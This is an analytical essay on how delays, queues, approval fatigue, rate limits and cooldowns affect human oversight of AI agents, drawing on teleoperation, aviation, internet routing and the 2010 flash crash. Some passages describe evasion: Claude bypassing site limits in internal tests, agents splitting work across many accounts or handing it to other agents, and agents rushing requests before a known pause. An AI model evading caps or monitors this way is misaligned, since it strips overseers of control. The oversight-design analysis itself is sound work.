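Suppose the price agent asks to send a large batch of requests to a new site. One batch in a hundred would do damage worth 10,000, so an unstopped batch costs 100 on average. A reviewer recognises every harmful batch but takes exactly 30 minutes, and each minute of waiting costs the company 2. If the hold ends before the reviewer decides, the batch goes out. With a hold of h minutes, the average total cost is

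100 + 2h if h is below 30

2h if h is 30 or more

The cost is 100 with no hold, 140 with a 20-minute hold, 60 with a 30-minute hold and 120 with a 60-minute hold. A 29-minute hold costs 158, because the company incurs almost the full cost of the wait and prevents nothing. Only holds longer than 79 minutes cost more. Here a moderate delay is worse than a shorter or somewhat longer one because the review has a deadline, and no oscillation is involved.

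Real review times vary, so the table compares a fixed 30-minute review with two cases that have the same average. In one, review times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. In the other, they follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are quick and a few take very long.

| Hold (minutes) | Cost if review takes exactly 30 minutes | Cost with a bell curve | Cost with an exponential distribution |
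| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 92 |
| 15 | 130 | 130 | 91 |
| 20 | 140 | 138 | 91 |
| 30 | 60 | 110 | 97 |
| 40 | 80 | 82 | 106 |
| 60 | 120 | 120 | 134 |

If review times follow the bell curve, the cost is highest with a hold of about 22 minutes and lowest with one of about 38. If a company set the hold to the average review time, half the reviews would finish too late.

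With the exponential distribution, the share of reviews still unfinished after h minutes is e^(−h/30), so the cost is

100·e^(−h/30) + 2h

It is lowest with a hold of about 15 minutes. Holds of middling length are no longer the worst choice, because some quick reviews finish during even a short hold. But the best hold now saves only 9 of the original 100, compared with 40 when the review takes exactly 30 minutes. The company would gain more from making review times predictable than from fine-tuning the hold.

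Letting the agent proceed as soon as the reviewer approves would gain as much. If review times are exponential, each further minute of waiting then costs 2 but brings a one-in-30 chance of a decision that saves 100, worth 3.3 on average. Waiting until the reviewer decides is therefore always best, and the average cost falls to 60.

This fails if some requests get lost and never receive a decision. The company then needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. Sending out an unreviewed batch costs 100 on average, so cancelling is better whenever the batch is worth less than that.

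### Queues lengthen the delay when alarms rise

Much of the variation in review times comes from queues. Suppose a team can decide 50 cases an hour and takes them in order of arrival. If cases arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Decided within 30 minutes |
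| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 99% |
| 45 | 12 minutes | 92% |
| 48 | 30 minutes | 63% |
| 49 | 60 minutes | 39% |

In every row, handling a case takes 1.2 minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Arrivals rise by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, but the average delay grows tenfold. At 48 cases an hour, delays average 30 minutes and have the same exponential distribution as in the earlier example. Running a team close to capacity therefore causes the variation in delays that makes a fixed hold inefficient.

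Some spare capacity shortens delays a great deal. If 49 cases arrive an hour, raising a team's capacity from 50 cases an hour to 55 would cut the average time from arrival to decision from 60 minutes to 10. More uniform cases would also shorten delays. With capacity still at 50, the average would fall to about 31 minutes if every case took exactly 1.2 minutes to review.

Alarms tend to come in bursts, and review delays continue after the burst ends. If 80 cases an hour arrive for two hours and the team can review 50 an hour, it falls about 60 cases behind, and the last of them waits 72 minutes. Once arrivals return to 40 an hour, the team needs another six hours to clear the backlog. A feedback loop that is stable with the usual delay may therefore become unstable just when something has gone wrong.

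Overload can also sustain itself when actions that go out before review cause new alarms. Suppose the team normally receives 40 cases an hour, each with a 30-minute hold, and each action that goes out before review causes half a new alarm on average. Normally, fewer than 1% of actions go out before review, so the extra alarms hardly matter. But if a burst keeps arrivals above about 48 an hour for long enough, the growing delay causes more actions to go out before review, and these cause more alarms than the team can handle. Eventually every action goes out before review, arrivals settle at 80 an hour, and the team stays overloaded after the original burst has ended.

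During a lasting overload, a team that reviews the oldest case first will spend all its time on actions that have already happened. If it instead moves these expired cases to a separate list and reviews only actions it can still stop, it can decide up to 50 of the 80 cases that arrive each hour in time. The other 30 cause 15 new alarms, so arrivals drop to 55 an hour and soon fall below capacity. Someone still has to repair the damage from the expired cases, but the team regains control of the new ones.

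### Operators who move and wait

People who control machines over a slow connection face delays even when no one reviews their actions. In the 1960s, engineers expected to operate robot arms in space from Earth and see each movement on a screen several seconds later. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how long people took to grasp a small block with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) then tested simple and complex tasks.

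Most of Ferrell's operators began to move and wait without anyone telling them to. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and only then made the next. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from data without delay. Roughly, the prediction is

time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and needs five waits, each lasting the delay plus a 0.2-second reaction time, it takes 26 seconds with a one-second delay and 38.5 seconds with a 3.5-second delay. The total time rises linearly with the delay, so these experiments show no intermediate delay that is worse than both shorter and longer ones.

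Later experiments had similar results. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three people stack blocks, move pegs and place plates with a more complex arm and a 3.5-second delay. All three alternated between moving and waiting without being told to. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but they overshot less with practice. The delay added the most time to precise positioning, which took many small movements, each followed by a wait. Black compared only one delay with none, so the results don't show the effects of delays in between.

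Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, tested several delays. Even at a quarter of a second, people moved and then waited. As the delay rose from zero to two seconds, the time they needed increased linearly, and their accuracy did not change. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, which probably encouraged them to wait.

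Waiting is harder when the machine has to keep moving. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. They slowed down as the delay grew, but their accuracy still fell, and both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (2014), Korte, Nair and colleagues had people guide a robot arm along a path. At delays above 1.5 seconds, participants alternated between moving and pausing, giving up speed for accuracy. When the experimenters set a pace that left no time for pauses, accuracy fell. Neither experiment found that performance recovered at longer delays.

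Moving and waiting avoids oscillation because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier movement has already removed. If each move removes a share g of the visible error, the error after the next wait is

x(n+1) = (1 − g)·x(n)

where n counts the moves. The error shrinks whenever g is between 0 and 2, however long the delay is. A move that removes 90% of the error leaves 10% after one wait. By comparison, the continuous overseer from the first-order loop leaves 37% per delay in the long run, even with the best gain.

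This works because a robot arm stays where it is while the operator waits. Waiting is less suited to problems that grow in the meantime. If a problem grows by a factor G during each wait, and the operator's correction is g times the error they saw, the error after the correction is (G − g) times the error they saw. For a problem that doubles every 10 minutes and a 30-minute wait, G is 8, so each correction must be between seven and nine times the observed error to shrink it. An overseer who misjudges the required correction by more than an eighth makes the problem worse.

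Pennington's operators also had a small on-screen arrow that immediately confirmed the computer had received their command. They found it most useful at long delays, because they knew from it that a result would eventually appear. A dashboard for AI permissions could confirm pending changes in the same way.

### Why people approve almost everything

A reviewer can only prevent harm that they recognise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported that users approved 93% of the requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default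 in Claude Code*.

A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless. If only one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Testing reviewers with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, stopped 937, or 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

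Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Part of the drop within sessions could also come from different people working through the long ones. But the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

These figures change the value of a hold. If the reviewer in the earlier example takes exactly 30 minutes and stops a share q of the harm, the cost with a 30-minute hold is

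100·(1 − q) + 60

The hold is worthwhile only if q is above 60%. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the cost would be 146, considerably more than without review. A classifier that stopped 89% of the harm within a few seconds would leave a cost of about 11. The testers were judging programming commands, so their rate may not apply to a trained review team. A company could measure its own team's rate by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the queue.

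Review delays also add up when an agent requests approval often. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission. If an agent needs approval every five minutes and its user checks in every half hour, one hour of work takes about six hours.

Many users respond by approving fewer actions and monitoring the agent more closely. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from preventing actions to correcting them afterwards, which is reasonable where mistakes are easy to undo.

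Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four automatic sessions at once but checks the agent's reviews of other teams' code himself before they go out. This focuses his attention on work where mistakes would affect other people, and having fewer requests to review makes him less likely to tire of them.

### Would a forced pause help?

A company could make reviewers wait, for example by disabling the approve button for ten seconds. None of the approval figures above come from a test of such a pause, so we can't tell from them whether it improves judgement. Korte and colleagues found that accuracy fell when people could not pause, but this is only indirect support. Their operators used the pause to see the result of their last movement, while a reviewer waiting for the button may learn nothing new.

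If reviewer fatigue comes from the number of requests, pausing on every request could make it worse. Ten seconds on each of 50 requests adds more than eight minutes to a session, and the reviewer still has to judge all 50. Pausing on only the three riskiest would add half a minute. Researchers could test whether this helps by randomly assigning some reviewers to have the pause and comparing how many dangerous commands each group stops.

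What people review may also matter. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands with little scrutiny. That is plausible, but users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the figure does not show that they notice danger in plans.

### Approvals that arrive after the situation has changed

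A careful approval can still be wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose the price agent asks to delete the 40 files in a folder of old price lists. The reviewer checks them and approves the request two hours later, but by then another agent has saved new data in the same folder. If the approval covers the whole folder, the price agent deletes the new data too.

The risk that an approval is out of date grows with the review delay. If relevant conditions change at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that nothing has changed is 95% after 6 minutes, 78% after 30 minutes and 61% after an hour. Approvals therefore become less reliable as a queue's delay goes from the first row of the table above to the last, even if the reviewers judge every case correctly. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published how often people's approvals of AI agents' actions are out of date.

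Programmers call a similar fault "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks something and acts on it after it has changed. The usual remedy also works for human approvals. An approval should list the exact files, amounts or recipients and should expire after a set time. Just before the action, a program compares the current situation with the approved one and sends the case back if they differ. This check must take much less time than the situation takes to change.

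Reviewers can also adjust a request rather than just accept or refuse it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of an AI system that orders goods for a warehouse. Before the order goes out, a person should be able to change its timing or quantity to suit the current situation. If the order has spent three days in a review queue, the quantity the system proposed is probably no longer right.

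Herrmann wants interventions to end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to reverse them. This would prevent an overseer's temporary restriction from staying in force after everyone has forgotten it. Automatic expiry would be a poor default for a restriction that protects against serious harm, since the danger could outlast the time limit.

### Choosing what to review, and how often

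Herrmann argues that if people have to intervene routinely, the company should replace or reconfigure the AI system. Human approval would then be reserved for a small number of important points. Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, organisations should set such checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Experts at an AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommended combining checkpoints with live monitoring, batch review and review by other AI systems, depending on how risky and reversible each action is. They would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, but a 97% approval rate is poor evidence of reliability if people approve out of habit.

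In batch review, a person examines many finished actions together. This costs less attention per action and can reveal a harmful series of steps that each look harmless, but problems continue until the next review. Suppose each session costs F, problems begin at a rate of p per hour, and each does damage d per hour until a reviewer finds it. With T hours between reviews, a problem runs for T/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is

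F/T + p·d·T/2

The best interval between reviews is √(2F/(p·d)), where F is the cost of a review session, p is the average number of problems that begin per hour, and d is the damage each problem does per hour. If a session costs 50, a problem begins every 100 hours on average, and each does damage of 4 per hour, the company should review every 50 hours. If problems became four times as frequent, it should halve the interval. The formula assumes that each problem does damage at a steady rate, so it gives far too long an interval for problems that double every few minutes.

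Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a review interval from how fast an AI system's quality declines. He starts with the highest share of correct outputs the system can sustain, subtracts the share the company requires and a penalty for the complexity of the work, and divides what remains by the rate of decline. For a partly reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, the result is

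(0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) ÷ 0.012 ≈ 5.3 time units

Azevedo recommends that people intervene at least that often. His simulations confirm that halving the rate of decline doubles the interval, but the formula overestimates the interval by about 20%, so 4.4 time units would be closer. He tested the formula only on simulated data that share its assumptions.

The result is also an average. When quality fluctuates at random, it will often fall below the requirement sooner, so a company that reviewed once per average interval would frequently be late. The company should also subtract the time needed for the review and any repair from the interval.

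Small errors in the inputs change the interval a great deal. If the highest sustainable quality were 0.84 instead of 0.86, the interval would shrink from 5.3 to 3.7 time units. If the company required 0.80 instead of 0.75, it would shrink to 1.2.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that a model's "time horizon" does not show how long an agent can safely remain unattended. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may finish a task that takes a human eight hours in half an hour, and by definition it fails at half of such tasks.

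Azevedo also calculates what share of an agent's outputs reviewers have to check. If the agent gets 55% of its outputs right, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, and the company requires 80% to be correct, they have to check at least 85% of the outputs. If the agent got 75% right, checking 31% would be enough. Improving the agent can therefore relieve a review queue more than hiring reviewers.

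Good reviewers can also hide a decline in an agent's accuracy. In Azevedo's software project, the agent's own outputs were correct 62% of the time and the reviewed outputs 90%. If the agent's accuracy fell to 52% and reviewers kept catching the same share of errors, the reviewed outputs would still be correct 87% of the time, but the agent would be making 26% more errors. If each error became a case for review, a team that had been receiving 40 cases an hour would receive more than 50 and fall steadily behind. Azevedo therefore advises companies to record accuracy both before and after correction.

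## Rate limits, cooldowns and planned pauses

A company whose reviewers are falling behind can rate-limit its agents instead of speeding up the reviewers. It may also limit how fast overseers can change an agent's settings, for example so that a faulty monitor can't remove all of the agent's permissions within minutes. Limiting the agents helps stability by giving overseers more time, while limiting corrections harms it by delaying them.

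### Slowing the agent

When a problem grows on its own, continuous correction works only if the growth rate times the reaction delay is below 1, so halving the growth rate doubles the longest workable delay. If the price agent's surplus doubles every 20 minutes instead of every 10, that limit rises from 14.4 to 28.8 minutes.

A cap has this effect only if it slows whatever drives the growth. Suppose a faulty instruction spreads among copies of the price agent through their messages. Halving the number of messages each copy may send halves the growth rate. A shared cap on the copies' total messages can do more, because growth stops being exponential once they reach it. Ten affected copies that double every 10 minutes become 640 in an hour. If a shared cap lets the instruction reach at most one new copy a minute, there are at most 70.

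A rate limit on each agent does little when many agents take part. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents averaged about 25 actions each over two and a half days. A limit of one action a minute would have allowed each of them 3,600 in that time.

Slower agents also produce evidence more slowly. If a monitor needs records of 14 actions to recognise a fault, halving the agent's pace doubles the time until the alarm, so the problem grows just as much before the alarm as it would without the rate limit. The limit helps only with the parts of the reaction delay that don't depend on the agent's pace, such as the time a human takes to decide.

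### How a speed limit delays corrections

Suppose an overseer keeps adjusting a setting, such as the number of cases per hour that agents may send to a review team. The overseer's target follows a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, so it changes at a rate of at most Aω. A rule prevents the actual setting from changing faster than R. If R is at least Aω, the setting follows the target exactly. If R is much smaller than Aω, the setting always changes at rate R and reverses direction only when it meets the target.

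The result is a triangular wave. The setting climbs from its middle to its peak in a quarter of a cycle, which lasts π/(2ω), so the peak is πR/(2ω). By then the wanted level has passed its own peak and is coming down. If φ (phi) is the lag between the two peaks, measured as an angle, the wanted level is at A·cos φ when they meet:

A·cos φ = πR/(2ω)

φ = arccos(πR/(2Aω))

Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, derives this formula for aircraft controls. For a sine wave, it is exact when R is below about 0.54 times Aω. At higher values of R, the setting keeps up for part of each cycle, and the lag disappears as R approaches Aω.

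| R ÷ (Aω) | Lag | Lag for a daily swing | Setting's swing ÷ wanted swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38° | 2.5 hours | 79% |
| 0.25 | 67° | 4.5 hours | 39% |
| 0.1 | 81° | 5.4 hours | 16% |

A rate limit adds more lag to larger swings, whereas an ordinary delay adds the same lag to all swings of the same frequency. If A doubles under the same rule, R ÷ (Aω) can fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the lag from 38° to 67°. A loop that is stable after small disturbances can therefore be unstable after large ones.

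### A queue that recovers from 60 extra cases but not from 100

Suppose a review team decides 50 cases an hour, and the company wants 200 cases waiting so that reviewers never run out of work. The overseer sees the length of the queue 2.5 hours late. For every two cases above the target, it wants to cut the inflow by one case an hour. If x is the surplus in the queue and v is the inflow minus 50, then

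dx/dt = v

wanted v = −0.5·x(t−2.5)

If v always equals its wanted value, this is the first-order loop from earlier, with gain times delay equal to 1.25. The loop is stable, and each swing lasts about 11 hours and is half the size of the one before.

Suppose a rule limits how much the inflow can change each hour to 4 cases per hour. If 60 extra cases arrive at once, the queue falls to 57 below target, rises to 52 above it, and eventually settles. If 100 extra cases arrive at once, the queue falls to 104 below target, rises to 108 above it, and swings further each time.

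The boundary lies at a swing that exactly repeats itself. Let q be a quarter of its cycle, k the gain and τ the delay. The inflow peaks at v = Rq just as the queue passes its target, and τ hours earlier the queue was Rτ(2q−τ)/2 below target. The peak comes when v meets its wanted value, which is k times that earlier shortfall. Solving for q gives

q = kτ²/(2(kτ−1))

and the queue swings by R·q²/2 to either side. In the example, q is 6.25 hours and the swing is 78 cases. Smaller swings die out and larger ones grow. Letting the inflow change twice as fast would raise the boundary to 156 cases. (The formula holds when kτ is between 1 and about 1.41.) If kτ is below 1, which here means a delay of less than two hours, no such swing exists and large swings shrink too.

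A cap on the size of a correction weakens large corrections without delaying them. If the rule instead kept the inflow between 40 and 60 cases an hour, a large surplus would take longer to clear, but the rule would not make the swings grow.

Both kinds of cap are dangerous when a problem grows by itself. Suppose the price agent's surplus doubles every 10 minutes, and each minute the overseer may lower traffic by at most 5 requests per hour. A surplus above 72 requests per hour then grows faster than the overseer can shrink it, even without delay.

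### Aircraft with slow controls

A pilot faces the same problem as the overseer of the queue. The angle of the aircraft's tail surface determines how fast the nose rises or falls, and the surface has a maximum turning speed. When a pilot's own corrections keep an aircraft swinging, engineers call it a pilot-induced oscillation.

Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, analyse the first flight of the X-15 rocket plane, an unpowered glide on June 8, 1959. Shortly before landing, the nose began to swing violently up and down about once every 1.9 seconds. The tail surface could turn by at most 15 degrees a second. Standard linear analysis did not predict an oscillation, because the rate limit does not matter if the pilot's commands swing the surface by only 3 degrees. Klyde and Mitchell found the aircraft clearly prone to oscillation with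 swings of 9 degrees or more. By the formula above, the lag is 37.5° of the cycle (about 0.2 seconds) for a swing of 9 degrees and 62° (about 0.33 seconds) for a swing of 15 degrees.

Oscillations involving rate limits damaged a YF-22 fighter and destroyed two Swedish JAS 39 Gripens. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) points out that designers often allow for how far a control can move but ignore how fast.

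A rate limit does not always cause trouble. In 1997, three pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew three simulated aircraft designs with seven rate limits, from 10 to 157 degrees a second. Klyde and Mitchell report that the design with naturally quick, steady responses never oscillated, even at 10 degrees a second. The pilots liked it slightly better at 30 degrees a second than with no added limit, because the limit softened its abrupt response. A second design, which had a filter between the stick and the controls, became somewhat prone to oscillation. The third had an unstable airframe and flew as well as the first only because a computer constantly corrected it. In that design, every reduction in the rate limit led to at least one growing oscillation.

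The result can also depend on the pilot. Seven pilots flew the third design in a later ground simulation with a low rate limit, and six lost control. The seventh corrected more gently and never reached the limit. If he had been the only tester, the manufacturer could have concluded that the aircraft was safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested with only one cautious overseer.

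Engineers can reduce the lag without faster controls. Saab changed the Gripen's software so that a control surface starts to reverse almost as soon as the pilot's command does, instead of first catching up with the old command. The German aerospace centre DLR shrinks large, fast commands to a size the control surface can follow. The overseer of the queue could similarly start raising the inflow as soon as the observed surplus begins to fall, and avoid asking for larger swings than the rule allows.

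### What agents do when they reach a cap

An agent that reaches its cap may queue its remaining work. Suppose the price agent may send 100 requests an hour but has 150 to send, so 50 wait. The overseer counts 100, and would still count 100 if the agent had 500 to send. To measure the agent's full workload, the overseer has to watch the queue as well as the traffic.

A queue can also delay enforcement. If the overseer bans a site but the platform checks permissions only when a request joins the queue, requests already queued for that site can keep going out for another half hour. As with out-of-date approvals, the platform can prevent this by checking again just before it sends each request.

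If the platform refuses extra requests instead of queueing them, agents may all try again at the same moment. Suppose it accepts 100 requests a second, and 1,000 agents try when the cap resets. It refuses 900 of them. If refused agents always try again after exactly 10 seconds, they all return together. Serving everyone then takes ten waves and 5,500 attempts, and the last agents get through 90 seconds after the reset. If each agent instead picks a random moment within 20 seconds of the reset, only about 50 try in any one second, so the platform can serve all 1,000 in that time with hardly any refusals.

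Agents usually don't know how many others are waiting, so programmers use randomised exponential backoff. After its first refusal, an agent waits a random time of up to one second. After each further refusal it doubles the upper limit, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds, until the attempts are spread out enough to succeed. The wait must be random because agents that double a fixed waiting time stay in step and still return in waves, just further apart.

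Backoff can also slow recovery. An agent that has started a 60-second wait stays idle even if the platform has capacity again after five seconds. Programmers therefore usually set a maximum wait.

A language model agent may also look for a way around the cap, as Claude did when it bypassed site limits in Anthropic's internal tests. If it spreads the work over 20 accounts, a cap of 100 requests an hour per account allows 2,000 an hour in total. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, warn that fake accounts and networks of hijacked computers can defeat rate limits even when every user must register. An agent can also hand work to other agents, each with its own cap.

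An overseer who counts only the first account's requests would then see traffic at the target level and might even loosen the cap. A cap on all traffic to a website is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on who sends the requests.

### Cooldowns after a correction

A cooldown is a period after a correction during which the overseer may not make another. Software that automatically adds and removes servers as demand changes often uses cooldowns because new servers take time to start.

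Suppose a website's traffic rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests a minute. Each server handles 100 requests a minute, so the site needs 12 servers instead of 10. New servers take four minutes to start, and the software checks every minute and orders two more whenever it detects an overload. Without a cooldown, it orders two at minutes 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the site ends up with 18. With a five-minute cooldown after each order, 12 servers are running by the time it can order again, so it orders no more. A three-minute cooldown would be too short, because the software would order two more a minute before the first two started.

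Cooldowns slow down large corrections. If traffic doubles to 2,000 requests a minute, the website needs ten more servers. If the software orders two at a time with a five-minute cooldown, the last two are ready after 24 minutes. If it instead calculates the whole shortfall and subtracts the servers it has already ordered, it can order all ten at once, and they are ready in four minutes.

The cooldown can also differ by direction. Too few servers usually do more harm than too many, so an operator might choose a short cooldown before adding servers and a long one before removing them. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI agent's permissions could wait a short time before restricting them again and longer before restoring them.

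### How damping slowed internet routes

A cooldown can go badly wrong if the software that imposes it counts one fault as several. The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. In the 1990s, some routes kept disappearing and returning, and the constant updates overloaded routers. Engineers responded with route flap damping, in which a router adds to a route's penalty each time the route changes and stops using the route when the penalty passes a threshold. The penalty halves every 15 minutes, and the router uses the route again once the penalty is low enough. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) lists the aims as reducing the load on routers and preventing lasting oscillations without slowing the recovery of well-behaved routes.

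Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that damping can greatly slow the recovery of a route that fails only once. When a route disappears, networks try detours through one another before they discover that none of them works. In an example with five fully connected networks, a router outside the group receives three changed routes and then a withdrawal, although only one connection has failed. With the default settings of the manufacturer Cisco, the changes add 500 each to the penalty and the withdrawal adds 1,000. The total of 2,500 exceeds the threshold of 2,000, so the router stops using the route until the penalty falls to 750. This takes

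15·log₂(2500/750) ≈ 26 minutes

Damping prolongs an outage most when the connection returns after a moderate delay, just as the worst hold is a moderate one that ends just before the review. In Mao and colleagues' simulations of this group, damping did no harm if the connection returned within 30 seconds, because the networks then combined the loss and the return into a single update, or after more than about 1,600 seconds (27 minutes), because the penalty had faded by then. In between, the router ignored a working route. A two-minute outage could therefore last almost half an hour, while a 20-second outage could end promptly.

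In larger groups, the simulated route took up to an hour to recover, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. Mao and colleagues confirmed on real routers that a single withdrawal can trigger the suppression. Their proposed fix, which ignores the series of steadily worse detours that typically follows a failure, removed the problem in every network layout they studied.

An AI overseer that suspends an agent after four alarms will suspend it over a single fault if that fault sets off all four. The overseer should group alarms by cause before counting them.

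### An update timer with a best value

Internet routers also rate-limit their own messages. By default, a router waits at least 30 seconds before sending the same neighbour another update about a route. Griffin and Premore found in 2001 that there is a best length for this wait, and that routes take longer to settle if it is shorter or longer.

In a simplified example, a router has 20 neighbours and needs half a second to process each message. If every neighbour sends one message per round, the router needs 10 seconds to process them all. Messages arrive faster than the router can handle them if the timer is shorter than 10 seconds, and the router is idle for part of each round if the timer is longer. If the networks need four rounds to agree on a route, agreement takes 40 seconds with a 10-second timer and two minutes with a 30-second timer. *The optimal rate-limiting timer of BGP for routing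 convergence* (2005) adds that a long enough timer lets routers discard several failing routes at once instead of announcing each in turn.

The best timer value differs between networks and depends on what other protections are in place. When Mao and colleagues shortened the timer to 5 seconds in their simulations, routes took longer to recover because routers sent more intermediate updates, each of which added to the damping penalty. An AI company could have the same problem if it sped up its alarms without adjusting a rule that counts them.

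Removing a rate limit can help at first and then do harm. *BGP convergence in an MRAI-free Internet* simulated networks that, one after another, stopped using MRAI, a timer that limits how often routers send route updates. Routing improved until only about 10% of networks still used the timer. Below that share, the number of messages after a lost route rose sharply, and routes could take longer to settle.

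### Five seconds without trading

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. Part of the cause was a program selling E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and then began trading them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

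This feedback loop sustains itself if each contract the program sells changes hands about 11 times in the next minute, including the first sale, because those trades create enough volume to keep the program selling at the same pace. If each contract changed hands more often, the program would sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The selling program continued until 2:51. The pause probably did not help by slowing that program, because five seconds without trading could have lowered a full minute's volume by only about 8%.

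CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. This is plausible, but CME also operated the safeguard, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause. If the explanation is right, the pause helped because it stopped the fall in prices while buyers could still respond. For AI oversight, this suggests that a pause should stop the agents but not the monitors and reviewers.

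The pause also has to be long enough for someone to react. Trading programs can place new orders within five seconds, but a human review team would barely have time to open the case. In June 2010, US regulators approved longer pauses for individual shares. These circuit breakers stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes (CNN Money, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

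A pause with a known trigger can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. Suppose a share has fallen 8%, and some owners fear that a halt at 10% will leave them unable to sell. If they sell early, they may push the fall to 10% and trigger a halt that would otherwise not have happened. Economists call this the magnet effect.

AI agents could behave similarly if they had a deadline to meet and knew a pause was coming. An agent that expects a pause after 1,000 actions might rush its most important requests through first, including some it would otherwise have checked more carefully. Slowing the agent gradually as it approaches the limit, or pausing it at an unpredictable point, would give it less reason to rush.

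### Puzzles and speed limits for AI

Recent work on throttling AI agents mostly measures the resources it uses or studies incentives. Kumar and colleagues built reasoning gates, which make an agent solve word puzzles before it can use a website. Each puzzle consists of clues from different subjects, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. A language model generates many more tokens (pieces of text) to solve a puzzle than to create one. The largest ratio was 9.2, for DeepSeek R1, and the average among reasoning models was 6.4.

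Kumar and colleagues also timed agents and people at the gates. The agents used either a website's ordinary pages or the Model Context Protocol, a direct connection for software.

| Who tried | Got through | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini, web pages | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3, web pages | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| o3-mini, direct connection | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| o3, direct connection | 10 of 10 | 17 s |
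| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |

Puzzle gates make large-scale access more expensive, but they don't reliably limit how fast agents get in. The same model took 17 times as long through one route as through the other, and a hundred agents can solve their puzzles at the same time and enter together. Once an agent is in, the website may let it continue for the rest of the session without another puzzle. The human participants did worse than the agents, so a website would need another way to admit human visitors. Kumar and colleagues suggest identity checks.

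The experiment did not test stability, because no overseer adjusted the puzzles' difficulty in response to traffic and it did not measure whether traffic settled or oscillated. If a website raised the difficulty whenever it was busy, the solving time would become part of a feedback loop. The website would have to allow for agents still working on earlier puzzles when it raised the difficulty again.

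In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who limits how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and revises the limit as evidence comes in. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this limit is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

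In the model, slower growth leaves more time for research and new laws, but it also delays the evidence that comes only from wider use. However, the firm in the model can never scale the technology back, so a regulator can't overcorrect and then reverse course. The proof therefore does not show whether a limit adjusted in response to delayed evidence would oscillate.

Researchers could test how a rate limit affects stability by fixing an overseer's reaction delay, varying the limit on either the agents or the overseer, and recording whether activity settles after a disturbance. They should include large disturbances, because the X-15 would have passed a test that used only small ones.

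## How far control theory carries over to AI oversight
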